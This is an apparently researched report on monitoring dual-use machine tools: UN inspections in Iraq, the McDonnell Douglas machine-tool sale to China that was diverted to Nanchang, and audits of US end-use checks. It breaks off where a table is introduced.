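UNSCOM chose about 50 "check points" to monitor instead of trying to follow every part in every factory. These were stages of production that a critical component had to pass through before anyone could assemble a missile. One check point was the flow-forming machine, which uses rollers to squeeze a spinning piece of metal into a thin, precise tube. Iraq needed such machines to make sections of the combustion chamber for a liquid-fuelled missile. They can also make rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so they mattered to the IAEA too.

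Cameras continuously monitored most of the check points. Staff in Baghdad and New York studied the images to work out what each machine was making, how many parts it had produced and of what quality. A missile cannot fly without a combustion chamber, so the number of chamber sections limited how many missiles Iraq could build. If Iraq could not account for some sections, it might have diverted them.

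The IAEA used video in a similar way at Um Al Ma'arik, a plant with a workshop of vertical boring machines, which turn a heavy workpiece on a horizontal table while a tool cuts it. In February 1994 the IAEA installed a surveillance system there to monitor "the nature of the work pieces", according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1994). An engineer can often tell what a part is for from its size and shape. Inspectors could also arrive unannounced and compare the work in progress with Iraq's declarations. By July the workshop had three video units. The IAEA had also installed cameras over the flow-forming machines at Nassr, the state company that had ordered Matrix Churchill's machines for rocket-launcher parts.

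Missile parts were harder to judge because Iraq could legally build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres. Its Samoud missile had a declared range of 149 kilometres. UNSCOM acknowledged that no technological boundary separates permitted missiles from longer-range ones, so a picture of a chamber section could not show whether the part was legal. From late 1997 inspectors also weighed sections of the Samoud, measured how much propellant it held, and checked that the missiles Iraq tested matched its declarations.

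UNSCOM was confident it could follow declared work on known machines. It did not expect to catch design work or the building of a few prototypes, even at a listed factory, because staff could clear away the evidence before a team arrived. Mass production would be harder to hide. UNSCOM was studying devices that could log data from the machines' control units to get a fuller record.

### Inspectors and access

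Cameras and tags saved labour, but UNSCOM considered its resident inspectors the centre of the system. Its missile team in Baghdad usually had five to seven technical experts, who made most of their visits without notice. By contrast, most buyers under US export licences never receive a visit. Across all its work in Iraq, including the search for old weapons, UNSCOM had more than 200 long-term staff and about 700 visiting experts a year. Its budget was around $35 million a year, and governments paid for much else, including salaries and surveillance flights.

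The inspectors often lacked experience. Governments typically lent experts for three to six months, too short to learn Iraq's programmes well. Iraqi officials also tracked the inspectors' movements and seem to have worked out when and where some inspections would happen.

In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1998), UNSCOM described the routine problems with monitoring. Iraq sent late or incorrect declarations and moved tagged equipment without proper notice. Teams found locked rooms for which nobody had a key. Some factory staff gave false answers, and some sites presented different people as director general to different teams. UNSCOM considered such incidents relatively few, but they reduced its confidence in the system.

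### Three weeks without inspections

On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer allow Americans to take part in UNSCOM's work. Monitoring stopped until 22 November. UNSCOM reported on 5 November that Iraq had moved significant dual-use equipment out of the cameras' view and that someone had tampered with the camera system. Iraq's foreign minister admitted the next day that Iraq had removed monitored items from their sites.

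When the inspectors returned, the IAEA carried out 49 inspections and radiation surveys in ten days. It found that Iraq had put back all the equipment it had moved, and saw no signs of banned work. UNSCOM asked Iraq for information about the items it had removed, but Iraq replied that this was unnecessary. After further inspections, UNSCOM reported in January 1998 that it had found no direct evidence of prohibited use.

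These findings are more reliable about where the machines were than about how Iraq used them. Inspectors could confirm that a machine was back in its place, but they had no continuous record of what it had made in the meantime. Iraq could have hidden a small batch of parts far more easily than a missing machine.

### Sovereignty and espionage

Iraq's account, *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, states that Iraq accepted Resolution 715 after UNSCOM promised to respect its sovereignty, dignity and security. It complains that the inspectors then brought many sites under monitoring without good technical reasons. In an October 1997 letter held in the United Nations archives, Iraq also accused the inspectors of arbitrarily destroying civilian equipment and of deliberately prolonging their work while the country was under embargo.

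The list of sites was broad and included breweries and drug factories, because fairly simple equipment can produce biological weapons. But UNSCOM made some concessions. When it checked the tags on missiles that the Iraqi army was using, it told Iraq ten days in advance which ones it wanted to see and let Iraq choose the place.

UNSCOM was open to accusations of spying because it depended heavily on governments, which lent it most of its staff and gave it intelligence. The United States also supplied its U-2 surveillance aircraft, which Iraq called a "US spy plane". UNSCOM could not easily have avoided this dependence, since only a few countries had people with the necessary missile expertise. In 1999 Inter Press Service reported that a spy scandal involving American members of UNSCOM, together with American and British air strikes, had hardened Iraq's opposition to renewed monitoring.

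### The end of monitoring and later findings

On 5 August 1998 Iraq suspended much of its cooperation. It still allowed monitoring at sites it routinely declared, but elsewhere it allowed only radiation surveys and environmental sampling. The IAEA warned the Security Council that this significantly reduced the assurance the agency could give. Inspectors could watch the declared machines but could not check whether Iraq was using others elsewhere. The Council called the decision totally unacceptable. Iraq reversed it on 14 November, when American and British air strikes were imminent, and the inspectors went back to work.

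The monitoring cameras and air sensors worked only as long as the Iraqi government allowed it. The inspectors left again in mid-December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain carried out air strikes. Iraq then disconnected the equipment, according to a CIA report cited in Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000).

The inspectors found little evidence that Iraq had misused machines under monitoring, but Iraq had deceived them before. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general who by Iraq's account had led the concealment of its weapons programmes, left the country. Iraq then handed over a large set of documents, which showed that it had seriously misled UNSCOM for four years. It had secretly worked on converting surface-to-air missiles to strike ground targets. UNSCOM also established that Iraq had imported banned missile gyroscopes in 1995, after the monitoring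 system was in place.

Inspections resumed in late 2002 under the IAEA and a new UN commission. The IAEA looked at where dual-purpose machine tools were and how Iraq had used them since 1998. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the agency had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*. But the missile inspectors reported that Iraq had rebuilt casting chambers that UNSCOM had destroyed, and that these could make motors for missiles able to fly well beyond 150 kilometres.

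After the invasion of March 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group could search without the Iraqi government's permission. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear weapons programme after 1991. But it learned that Iraq's atomic energy commission had bought high-precision machine tools for a classified modernisation project. The minister for military industry believed these tools were more accurate than anything his own companies had.

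The inspectors also lost much of their information about the machines because of the war. The new UN commission had tagged thousands of pieces of equipment, but its spokesman told RFE/RL (2004) that it was losing information as sites were destroyed. According to RFE/RL, the IAEA saw in satellite photographs that entire buildings had been dismantled, and the high-precision equipment inside them was gone. The United States had barred IAEA monitors from returning to look for it.

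## McDonnell Douglas: licence conditions on machine tools sold to China

In September 1994 the US Commerce Department licensed the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to sell 19 controlled machine tools to a Chinese state company, subject to 14 conditions. Six months later McDonnell Douglas learned that six of the machines were at a factory in Nanchang that built military aircraft and cruise missiles. McDonnell Douglas was responsible for almost all the checking in China, even though it had a much larger contract with the buyer to protect, whereas UN inspectors in Iraq could enter any workshop without warning.

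### The plant and the buyer

McDonnell Douglas was closing a government-owned plant in Columbus, Ohio, whose machines had made parts for the B-1 bomber, the C-17 military transport and the Peacekeeper nuclear missile. It sold machine tools from the plant to the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC). GAO, which audited the sale in 1996, described CATIC as the main purchasing arm of China's military and of many commercial aviation organisations.

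The two companies had already agreed in 1992 to build 40 airliners together in China for its main domestic routes. The project, called Trunkliner, was reportedly worth about $1 billion, and Chinese factories would make about three-quarters of each airframe. In September 1993, while the two companies were still negotiating over the Columbus machines, CATIC wrote that the outcome would have "a big influence" on Trunkliner.

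McDonnell Douglas and CATIC signed the deal in February 1994 for $5.4 million. Much of what CATIC bought needed no export licence, including desks, chairs and shelving. According to Boeing (1999), which had taken over McDonnell Douglas two years earlier, the machines that needed licences accounted for about $1.4 million of the price.

The contract made McDonnell Douglas responsible for getting the licences and CATIC responsible for shipping the machines, according to *United States of America v. Robert Hitt* (2001), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the later criminal case. McDonnell Douglas therefore had to answer for the licence conditions without controlling where the machines were sent.

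McDonnell Douglas applied for the licences on 26 May 1994. It named the end user as the CATIC Machining Center in Beijing, which would use the machines only for Trunkliner and related work. The centre did not exist, and construction was due to start in October. The company wanted to ship the machines at once and let CATIC store them until the building was ready.

Commerce did not make a pre-licence check, since there was no building to visit. Its officials told GAO that they had approved machine tools for unbuilt factories before, because large machines are easier to install during construction, but they could not readily give an example.

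### The argument over capacity

The applications went straight to a committee of senior officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who argued about them through the summer. The main dispute was between Commerce, which wanted to approve the sale, and Defense.

The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the machines' capacity was "above and beyond" what 40 airliners would need, even though the plan was to build ten aircraft a year. GAO gives this conclusion but not the machine hours or part counts behind it, and much of the information about the machines' military significance was classified.

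The need for the machine tools was also shrinking. In May 1994 McDonnell Douglas and CATIC agreed in principle to build only 20 of the 40 airliners in China and the rest in California. Defense officials learned of this from press reports in July. In August the company assured them that it had "a firm binding contract" for 40. It signed the agreement reducing the number to be built in China in November.

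McDonnell Douglas replied that many of the machines were necessary to make particular parts, whether China built one aircraft or a hundred. This is a reasonable engineering argument, because a factory that has to make a five-axis part needs a five-axis machine, even if the machine then stands idle for most of the year. But Defense was worried about the idle time. Its officials also feared that the American machines would take over civilian work and free other machines in China for military production. CATIC could then obey every licence condition and the sale would still help China's arms industry.

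Commerce considered the risk of diversion low. McDonnell Douglas staff were supposed to work at the new centre for at least four years, so they would see what happened there. The machines were between 9 and 26 years old, and China could buy similar or better ones elsewhere.

The age of the machines was a weak argument. Government experts told GAO that machine tools last a long time and are easy to upgrade with new electronics, and that many American aerospace plants used machines about as old. The argument about foreign suppliers was stronger, because Japanese, German and other firms were marketing advanced machine tools in China. After CoCom ended, its former members no longer had to notify one another before such a sale.

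McDonnell Douglas pressed for a quick decision. It told the agencies that the Air Force was making it leave the plant by 5 July and that storage was costing $45,000 a month. Air Force officials told GAO that the company had picked the date itself. The Air Force charged it nothing until September, and then about $7,500 a month.

The Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency at first objected strongly or recommended denial. They dropped their opposition after the agencies added conditions. Several Defense officials told GAO that the senior committee would probably have approved the sale anyway, and that conditions were the best Defense could get.

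### Fourteen conditions

The table paraphrases GAO's list of the conditions. "Offset" work means making parts in China for McDonnell Douglas's own aircraft, as part of the Trunkliner deal.

| Condition | Who was to check it, and how |
|---|---|
| 1. The controllers run only programs for Trunkliner or offset parts | McDonnell Douglas, in quarterly inspections and reports |
| 2. Passwords limit the controllers, where applicable, to authorised staff and parts | McDonnell Douglas, which reports any discrepancy each quarter |
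| 3. The machines go to the CATIC Machining Center, or to a single store until it is ready | McDonnell Douglas, which inspects the store, reports any move and certifies installation |
| 4. A meter on each machine records its running time | Defense and Commerce, which receive a logbook of daily readings each quarter |
| 5. McDonnell Douglas may inspect the machines wherever they are | McDonnell Douglas reports quarterly for two years after installation; a US official also visits after installation |
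| 6. No resale, transfer or re-export without US approval | No separate check, though an inspection could reveal a missing machine |
| 7. Civilian use only, for Trunkliner and offset work | McDonnell Douglas, in its quarterly reports |
| 8. No military or nuclear users or uses | McDonnell Douglas, in its quarterly reports |
| 9. No technical data beyond what normal operation and repair require | No check specified |
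| 10. McDonnell Douglas informs the end user of all the conditions | No check specified |
| 11. Senior CATIC officials give an assurance about the end user and end use | The US embassy in Beijing, which obtains it before Commerce issues the licences |
| 12. Company staff and contractors who visit the centre report how CATIC is using the machines | The visitors, who tell Commerce at once about any unauthorised use |
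| 13. CATIC sends no controlled parts made on the machines to Libya, Cuba or North Korea | No check specified |
| 14. McDonnell Douglas reports any change to the contract for 40 aircraft | McDonnell Douglas; the government takes any spare capacity into account in later licence decisions |

The agencies copied many of these conditions from earlier licences for similar equipment, and some officials doubted the conditions would work. One pointed out that a visitor from McDonnell Douglas could tell that a part was not for a Trunkliner, but not whether it was for a weapon or some other commercial product. Others noted that a meter shows how long a machine has run, but not what it has made.

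The meters could still have helped with the problem of spare capacity. If the airliner parts needed 1,000 hours a year on a machine and the logbook showed 3,000, someone could have asked about the difference. But that would have depended on an estimate of the hours needed for each aircraft, and none of the 14 conditions required one.

The embassy obtained CATIC's written assurance on 13 September 1994. It also reported to Commerce and State that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre, which might be near Beijing or at an aircraft company in another city. Commerce issued the licences the next day. Its officials told GAO that they had discussed the matter with McDonnell Douglas before issuing them, but they had no record of the discussion, and the company knew of no evidence that it took place. Defense officials said they never received the embassy's cable.

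### Six machines in Nanchang

CATIC shipped the machines to China between November 1994 and February 1995. On 24 March, McDonnell Douglas staff in China went to check on them and found that they had been split up. Some were still in their crates at two places in the port of Tianjin, near Beijing. The other six had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which had no part in Trunkliner.

The following distribution is based on GAO's figures, with the Tianjin numbers calculated by subtraction. Gantry profilers are large machines that cut long structural parts such as wing spars. A stretch press forms sheet metal around a mould.

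| Machines | Licensed | In Nanchang | In Tianjin | Still in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-axis milling machines and machining centres | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Five-axis gantry profilers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Four-axis profiler | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-axis milling machines | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Coordinate measuring machines | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hydraulic stretch press | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

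Only one of the ten five-axis machines had reached the military factory. CATIC had leased the four gantry profilers to Monitor Aerospace, a New York supplier that was also CATIC's intended partner in the Beijing centre.

McDonnell Douglas reported all this to Commerce and Defense in writing on 4 April 1995. CATIC explained that it had not had enough room to store everything in one place. In July it wrote that its talks with Monitor had failed, so there would be no centre, and that it wanted to sell the six machines to Nanchang. It promised to keep them packed until Commerce agreed. On 1 August McDonnell Douglas applied for permission to leave the machines at Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles.

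Three weeks later two McDonnell Douglas managers visited Nanchang and saw the machines for the first time. Five were in crates. The stretch press was partly assembled in a new building that Nanchang had designed for it. The building had no electricity, and the press was not working. Nanchang's vice-president apologised in a letter that September, explaining that the factory had expected permission and had started early to save time.

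No US official went to see the machines in Nanchang, because the Chinese government objected to post-shipment checks.

### Suspension, delay and the move to Shanghai

Six weeks after learning of the diversion, Commerce suspended the licences for the four gantry profilers and told McDonnell Douglas that the other machines should be stored at a single location in Tianjin. In September, it told the company that the six machines could not stay in Nanchang.

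The Commerce Department's enforcement office did not open an investigation until November 1995, about six months after the first reports and after the Defense Department formally asked for one. A senior official told GAO that the licensing staff could already correct the problem by suspending or changing the licences. Commerce also said it had needed to keep McDonnell Douglas's cooperation.

The enforcement office's Los Angeles branch then asked for a temporary denial order, which would have cut CATIC off from all US exports. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reproduces much of the request. The branch argued that CATIC had broken the conditions deliberately, since nobody builds a special foundation and building for a machine by mistake, and that it might do so again at any time. Headquarters refused because it found the evidence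 insufficient. Officials explained that such an order is meant to prevent an imminent violation, not to punish a past one.

The request was also seriously wrong in stating that the press in Nanchang was operational. McDonnell Douglas inspected the press again in February 1996 and found that it was not connected to electric or hydraulic power.

In October 1995 McDonnell Douglas proposed moving all the machine tools to the Shanghai factory that assembled the Trunkliners, where it had 14 American staff. The agencies agreed in February 1996. They kept conditions similar to the original ones, gave the company 120 days to finish the move, and required it to report the machines' location until they were in operation. Five of the six Nanchang machines had already been moved to Shanghai about a week before the approval.

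In April a US embassy official inspected the machines in Shanghai. The official could not open all of the more than 100 crates but found parts of every machine except the press, which was still on its way. The last pieces of the press arrived on 5 August 1996, about 17 months after the diversion became known. Managers in Shanghai told GAO that they already had two presses and had no plans to use a third, which supports the Defense Intelligence Agency's view that CATIC had bought more than the airliners needed.

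### Which conditions worked

GAO concluded that the machines left Nanchang before anyone could misuse them. It added that the Chinese had only partly installed the press because the diversion was discovered. The evidence from inside Nanchang came from McDonnell Douglas, which had an interest in showing that no harm had been done. But the company photographed the crates, and the prosecutors who later charged it also accepted that China's military aerospace industry had not used the machines.

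The most useful condition was the requirement to keep the machines in a single store. An inspector did not have to judge what a part was for or read a meter. It was enough to count crates, and because McDonnell Douglas had to report on the store, it went to look about five weeks after the last shipment. Commerce and Defense officials credited this inspection with catching the diversion promptly. (The prosecutors gave a different account, in which the company reported the problem in response to an inquiry from Commerce.)

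CATIC's written assurance did not stop the diversion, but a senior Commerce official told GAO that it gave the government leverage to insist that CATIC move the machines. CATIC had other reasons to cooperate, since it still wanted American goods and had an airliner project to finish.

The conditions on use were never tested, because the meters, logbooks, passwords and official visit all depended on the machines being installed, and in August 1996 most of them were still in crates. The case therefore offers no evidence that these measures would have detected someone making military parts on a machine installed in the approved building. Commerce's argument about American staff on site had the same weakness, because without a machining centre the staff had nowhere to work.

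McDonnell Douglas had mixed motives throughout. It reported the diversion within two weeks, then asked the Commerce Department to approve the diversion after the fact. The licence conditions required the company to report where the machines were, but did not stop it from arguing on its customer's behalf.

### China's reply

In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives presented the purchase as part of a Chinese effort to acquire military technology. *Absurd Logic*, a chapter of the Chinese government's official response that July, called the deal an ordinary purchase of worn second-hand equipment at 25 to 30 percent of the price of new machines, and described the condition of all 19. It said ten dated from 1966 to 1968, though their owners had refitted them in the 1980s. Several still needed major repairs, and a lack of money had prevented the installation of the press.

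The list has seven five-axis machines and four four-axis machines, while GAO's has ten five-axis machines and one four-axis machine, a difference that matters for export control.

China's main argument was that CATIC had left the four most advanced machines, the gantry profilers, on lease in New York, and would have taken those first if it had wanted the equipment for military use. The lease suggests that CATIC was in no hurry to get its best machines to China, but the lease was temporary, and Commerce suspended the licences before it ended. In its reply, China admitted only that the factory in Nanchang had unpacked the press too early. It did not explain why the press and five other machines were there.

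### The indictment and the settlements

On 19 October 1999 a federal grand jury indicted McDonnell Douglas, CATIC, three CATIC affiliates and three individuals on 16 counts. The charges concerned 13 of the machines. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced them jointly with the prosecutors, who alleged much more than GAO had found:

- CATIC had first asked about the machines for a military project.
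- Officials from Nanchang had inspected the Columbus plant, and McDonnell Douglas had not told Commerce.
- CATIC had sold some of the controlled machines to Nanchang before McDonnell Douglas even applied for the licences.
- McDonnell Douglas had concealed that the Trunkliner contract was in jeopardy and under negotiation.

Boeing denied that McDonnell Douglas had committed any crime. It maintained that Trunkliner had been an active project, that CATIC had intended to build the centre, and that the agencies had known everything the company knew. GAO's evidence partly supports both sides. McDonnell Douglas assured Defense that it had a firm contract for 40 aircraft while it was negotiating a cut. But at least part of the government knew of the planned change, because the Commerce Secretary had acknowledged it in a letter to a Chinese vice premier a month before the department issued the licences.

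The case against Robert Hitt, the company's China programme director, failed because prosecutors charged him too late. Hitt was one of the two managers who had found the press in Nanchang. He was charged with conspiracy, which has a five-year time limit, so prosecutors had to show that the conspiracy was still going on after 19 October 1994. In May 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled, by two votes to one, that the conspiracy alleged in the indictment had ended five weeks before that date, on 14 September 1994, when Commerce issued the licences.

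The court's reasoning also shows that the indictment accused McDonnell Douglas of little in the diversion itself. According to the indictment, CATIC wanted to use the machines without restrictions at undisclosed sites, while McDonnell Douglas wanted to keep a valuable customer, get its licences quickly and avoid storage costs. The grand jury did not allege that the company shared CATIC's aim of diverting the machines. The Los Angeles Times' *Export Case Ruling May Favor Boeing* reported that the ruling might also weaken the case against the company, because Hitt's knowledge was an element of that case.

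Three days later CATIC's California subsidiary, TAL Industries, pleaded no contest to one felony, which covered a false statement about one machine, the stretch press. TAL did not formally admit guilt, but it accepted that the government could prove its case at trial, and the plea counted as a conviction. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity and Enters Plea* (2001), a TAL manager certified in April 1994 that the press would stay in a Beijing warehouse until the factory was ready. TAL knew this was false, and the press went to Nanchang.

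TAL paid a $1 million criminal fine and a $1.32 million civil penalty, and lost its US export privileges for ten years. Commerce had accused TAL and the other CATIC companies of 24 violations each. *FY 2001 Criminal Cases*, a set of Commerce enforcement tables, lists the 24 as one conspiracy, 13 false statements and ten licence breaches. CATIC received a five-year ban on US exports, but Commerce suspended all of it provided CATIC committed no further violations.

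McDonnell Douglas settled on 14 November 2001 for $2.12 million, the maximum civil penalty for the alleged violations and more than Boeing's estimate of the controlled machines' value. The Justice Department dropped all the criminal charges. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001), an assistant secretary said the case showed exporters would be "strictly accountable" for misrepresentations and for obeying licence conditions.

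Boeing (2001) said that the settlement confirmed McDonnell Douglas had done nothing wrong and that the company had paid only because the law made it liable for what others did. This claim goes further than the settlement, which left Commerce's allegations of false statements neither admitted nor proved.

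## United States end-use checks and what auditors found

McDonnell Douglas's own staff found the machines in Nanchang, and no US official went to see them there. When an exporter has no staff at the buyer's site, any inspection falls to the US government. Its officials carried out 1,786 post-shipment verifications in the year to September 2025, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Auditors have reviewed this work repeatedly since the late 1990s and found that officials visit few buyers, many visits establish little, and BIS often fails to act on the results.

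### Who visits and what they record

BIS specialists use shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to pick which exports to check. They notify the foreign company, its government or both, so the buyer often knows about the visit in advance. An official then visits the site and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026).

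In the early 2000s, most of the people making end-use checks were special agents based in the United States. They can make arrests at home but have no authority to investigate during checks abroad. They typically travelled in teams of two for two to three weeks. Commerce wrote in 2003 that its latest trips to India and Hong Kong had covered about 40 checks each, which would mean three or four every working day.

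Today, export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates make about 88 percent of the checks, and other officials make some of the rest. In 2025 GAO examined firearms checks made by staff of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that promotes US exports. It found that BIS had given them no guidance on qualifications or on how to stay impartial.

The visitor's main task is to find the goods and see how the buyer is using them. In 2004 a check had four possible results. It was favourable if the item was at the licensed location and was being used as stated. It was unfavourable if officials found a discrepancy, which in one case was that there was no business at the buyer's address. A check was inconclusive if officials could not complete it, for instance because the company refused them entry or ignored their request to meet. It was limited if they could account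 for only part of the shipment. BIS now rates checks as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The last rating covers any check that the officer could not complete.

### The 2004 audit

The Commerce Department approved 26,340 export licences in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. GAO's 2004 audit focused on the 7,680 licences for 14 "countries of concern", including China, India, Israel and Russia. GAO chose countries that appeared on at least five of 12 US government lists of possible supporters of terrorism or weapons proliferation. Officials had attached conditions to 99 percent of these 7,680 licences and completed 428 post-shipment checks, equal to about 6 percent of the total.

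GAO's auditors read the trip reports and cables for all 428 checks. They surveyed 35 special agents who had made such visits, and 26 replied. They also met or spoke with 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and watched a team carry out a check in Russia.

Officials had rated 82 percent of the checks favourable, but many of these ratings rested on weak evidence. In 104 checks, officials visited the importer's office instead of the company using the item, yet they rated 57 of these favourable. They also gave 62 favourable ratings, possibly including some of those 57, without seeing the item. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations to customers. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere in the country, and the agents gave a favourable rating on the company's word.

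Licence conditions got even less attention. Agents often just asked whether the buyer was obeying them, and nine of the 25 companies said officials had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify them. Only five companies had a copy of the conditions, and another 13 said they knew them but had no written copy. When the auditors asked one Indian company for its licence conditions, it produced the sales contract, because it thought "conditions" meant the terms of payment.

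The agents often lacked the training to judge what they saw. More than three-quarters of those who replied had no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security, sensors and lasers, marine systems or space propulsion. Those technologies accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern. Machine tools seemed less of a problem. About two-thirds of the agents said it was easy to assess compliance with conditions on machine tools and digital computers, though the survey did not test whether they were right.

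Better preparation could make a visit more useful. In February 2003 Commerce and Defense engineers spent a day learning about some chip-making tools and how to tell whether a buyer was keeping to the licence. They then inspected the tools in China and concluded that the company had complied.

Even an unfavourable result had limited consequences. Commerce put 53 companies on an internal Watch List after 81 unfavourable checks worldwide. It then examined their licence applications more closely but could still approve them. The list was secret, so other US exporters could not use it to avoid a suspect buyer. A senior official played down an unfavourable check as the opinion of two individuals. Officials also told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a check.

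### Commerce's reply

Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of these visits. It said a visit could confirm that an item had reached the stated user for the stated use, but only "at one point in time", and could not enforce every condition or provide a lifetime guarantee. Commerce also argued that checks inform later licensing decisions. It had recently refused a licence after a check found the buyer illegally diverting crime-control equipment to China. It said prosecutions, talks with industry and screening buyers also helped prevent diversion.

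Much of this is right, but it supports the auditors' main conclusion. A machine tool may work for decades after the inspector leaves. If a favourable rating describes only the day of the visit, it is weak evidence of how the machine is used on other days, and weaker still if the official never saw the machine. GAO also noted that Commerce, in its own guidance, called these checks the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export.

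The overall rate of 82 percent is also hard to interpret. Commerce aimed its checks at sensitive items and risky destinations, so compliance elsewhere may have been better, but officials may also have missed violations at companies that passed. In a separate audit of exports related to cruise missiles and drones, GAO concluded that there had been too few visits to determine how far buyers were complying. BIS responded by reviewing some of these exports, and the results were largely favourable.

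Commerce agreed that officials should not have rated the most doubtful examples favourable, and it accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations. By June 2006, GAO had recorded several changes. Commerce required agents to take the licence conditions on visits, and it counted a visit as successful only if they could check compliance. A new regulation required exporters to give end users the conditions in writing. Commerce also updated its training, which had started slowly, with only two agents having taken the new course by December 2003.

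### The odds of a visit

As a rough estimate, a buyer with one licence had about a 6 percent chance of a visit from an inspector, based on dividing the audit's 428 checks by its 7,680 licences.

A smuggling network may use many licences through different companies. If officials choose licences independently of one another, the chance of at least one visit is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for each licence and n is the number of licences. With 20 licences, the chance that all of them escape a visit is 0.944 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 32 percent. The network therefore has about a 68 percent chance of receiving at least one visit.

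A visit is not a detection. Suppose that a visit to a diverted item has an even chance of exposing the diversion. The chance of exposure per licence is then half of 5.6 percent, and the figure for the network falls from 68 percent to about 43 percent. If only one visit in five exposes the diversion, it falls to about 20 percent. (These detection rates are illustrative, since none of the audits measured how often a visit reveals a diversion.)

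The odds of a check also depended on how Commerce chose its targets. About 72 percent of the 428 checks involved what it called choke-point technologies, meaning items that would significantly advance a weapons programme or that were sought by terrorists or would-be nuclear states. Buyers of these items were more likely to be visited than buyers of less sensitive goods. Some checks were on goods exported without a licence, so the true share of licences checked was slightly below 6 percent.

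Companies in a network may also share an address, a director or a shipping agent. Officials who notice the connection can use one failed end-use check to find the other companies. Otherwise, the network can replace the company that failed and keep operating.

### An attempt to check every computer

From 1996, US firms could sell fairly powerful computers without a licence to buyers in countries such as China, India and Russia if the firms themselves judged the buyer to be civilian. In 1997 it emerged that several of these computers had gone to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and one military user in China. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law that November, required exporters to notify Commerce before such sales. It also required Commerce to inspect every computer above a set speed that went to any of about 50 countries, with or without a licence.

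The speed limit was 2,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The unusually specific guidelines for these visits required officials to record the machine's serial number and, if possible, find out whether the owner had upgraded it. Officials also had to ask who could use it remotely and for what, and judge whether the security around it seemed too strict for a commercial site.

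In the first year, US firms exported 390 such computers, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 percent, according to GAO. Officials checked one of the 191 computers sent to China and 103 of the 199 sent to other countries, about half. All 104 completed checks had favourable results. But an unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers illegally to a military user, and Commerce opened an investigation.

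Universal checking meant that officials no longer had to choose which buyers to visit, but it did not make the visits more informative. In May 2000 GAO told Congress, in testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that visits as traditionally conducted did not verify how a computer was being used. An inspector could see the machine and its surroundings, but not the work it had done before the visit.

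Commerce complained that the law took agents away from investigations and predicted that checking every computer would soon be impossible because computers were getting faster and cheaper. GAO noted that Commerce could not name any other check it had missed as a result and had not analyzed when the task would become impossible. Still, Commerce was right about speed. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the original limit. Without a higher limit, officials would have had to inspect ordinary office machines.

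The government relaxed the inspection rule by raising the threshold. In July 1999 it announced a higher threshold for advance notices, but the duty to inspect still began at 2,000 MTOPS. The version of the law in Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires inspections only above the notification threshold. A rule reproduced by vLex raised that threshold from 28,000 to 85,000 MTOPS in March 2001.

Critics of the law also argued that buyers could get similar computers from other countries or link cheaper ones together. Its defenders worried about helping nuclear weapons programmes, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207. Part of the system was still in place in July 2026, when the Code of Federal Regulations' *High performance computers* entry required reports on exports of certain computers to the same group of countries.

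### China's consent

BIS has no right to enter a building in another country, so every visit needs the buyer's consent and often its government's. In the early 2000s, China set the tightest limits on these visits. Hong Kong let US officials check whatever they wished without notice, and so did Russia, although some Russian state bodies required clearance in advance. India at first refused access to some sites but opened all the requested ones in May 2003.

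Before June 1998, China did not permit post-shipment checks on these computers, citing sovereignty. That month the US Commerce Department and China's trade ministry signed a legally nonbinding memorandum allowing some visits. It did not cover earlier exports, which ruled out checks on 105 of the 191 computers sent to China in the first year of universal checking. Another 82 lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement called for, because US rules did not yet require exporters to obtain one. Visits were pending for only three of the unchecked computers in China.

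By 2003 China followed a fixed procedure for each visit and limited the number per year. In September 2003 a Chinese trade ministry official told GAO's auditors that a new arrangement, then under negotiation, would cover more kinds of goods. The two governments concluded it through an exchange of letters in April 2004. The understanding set agreed terms for the visits, but the trade ministry still arranged them and could delay them.

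Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, it moves to put a company on its Unverified List if the company's government prevents a check for 60 days. US exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions to supply the company. If the government blocks the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which has much stricter licence requirements. A company that has done nothing wrong can therefore lose access to American goods because of its government's refusal. This gives it a reason to press officials at home to let the inspectors in.

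The number of checks rose after the policy began. The table uses figures from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which covers exports to China and Hong Kong.

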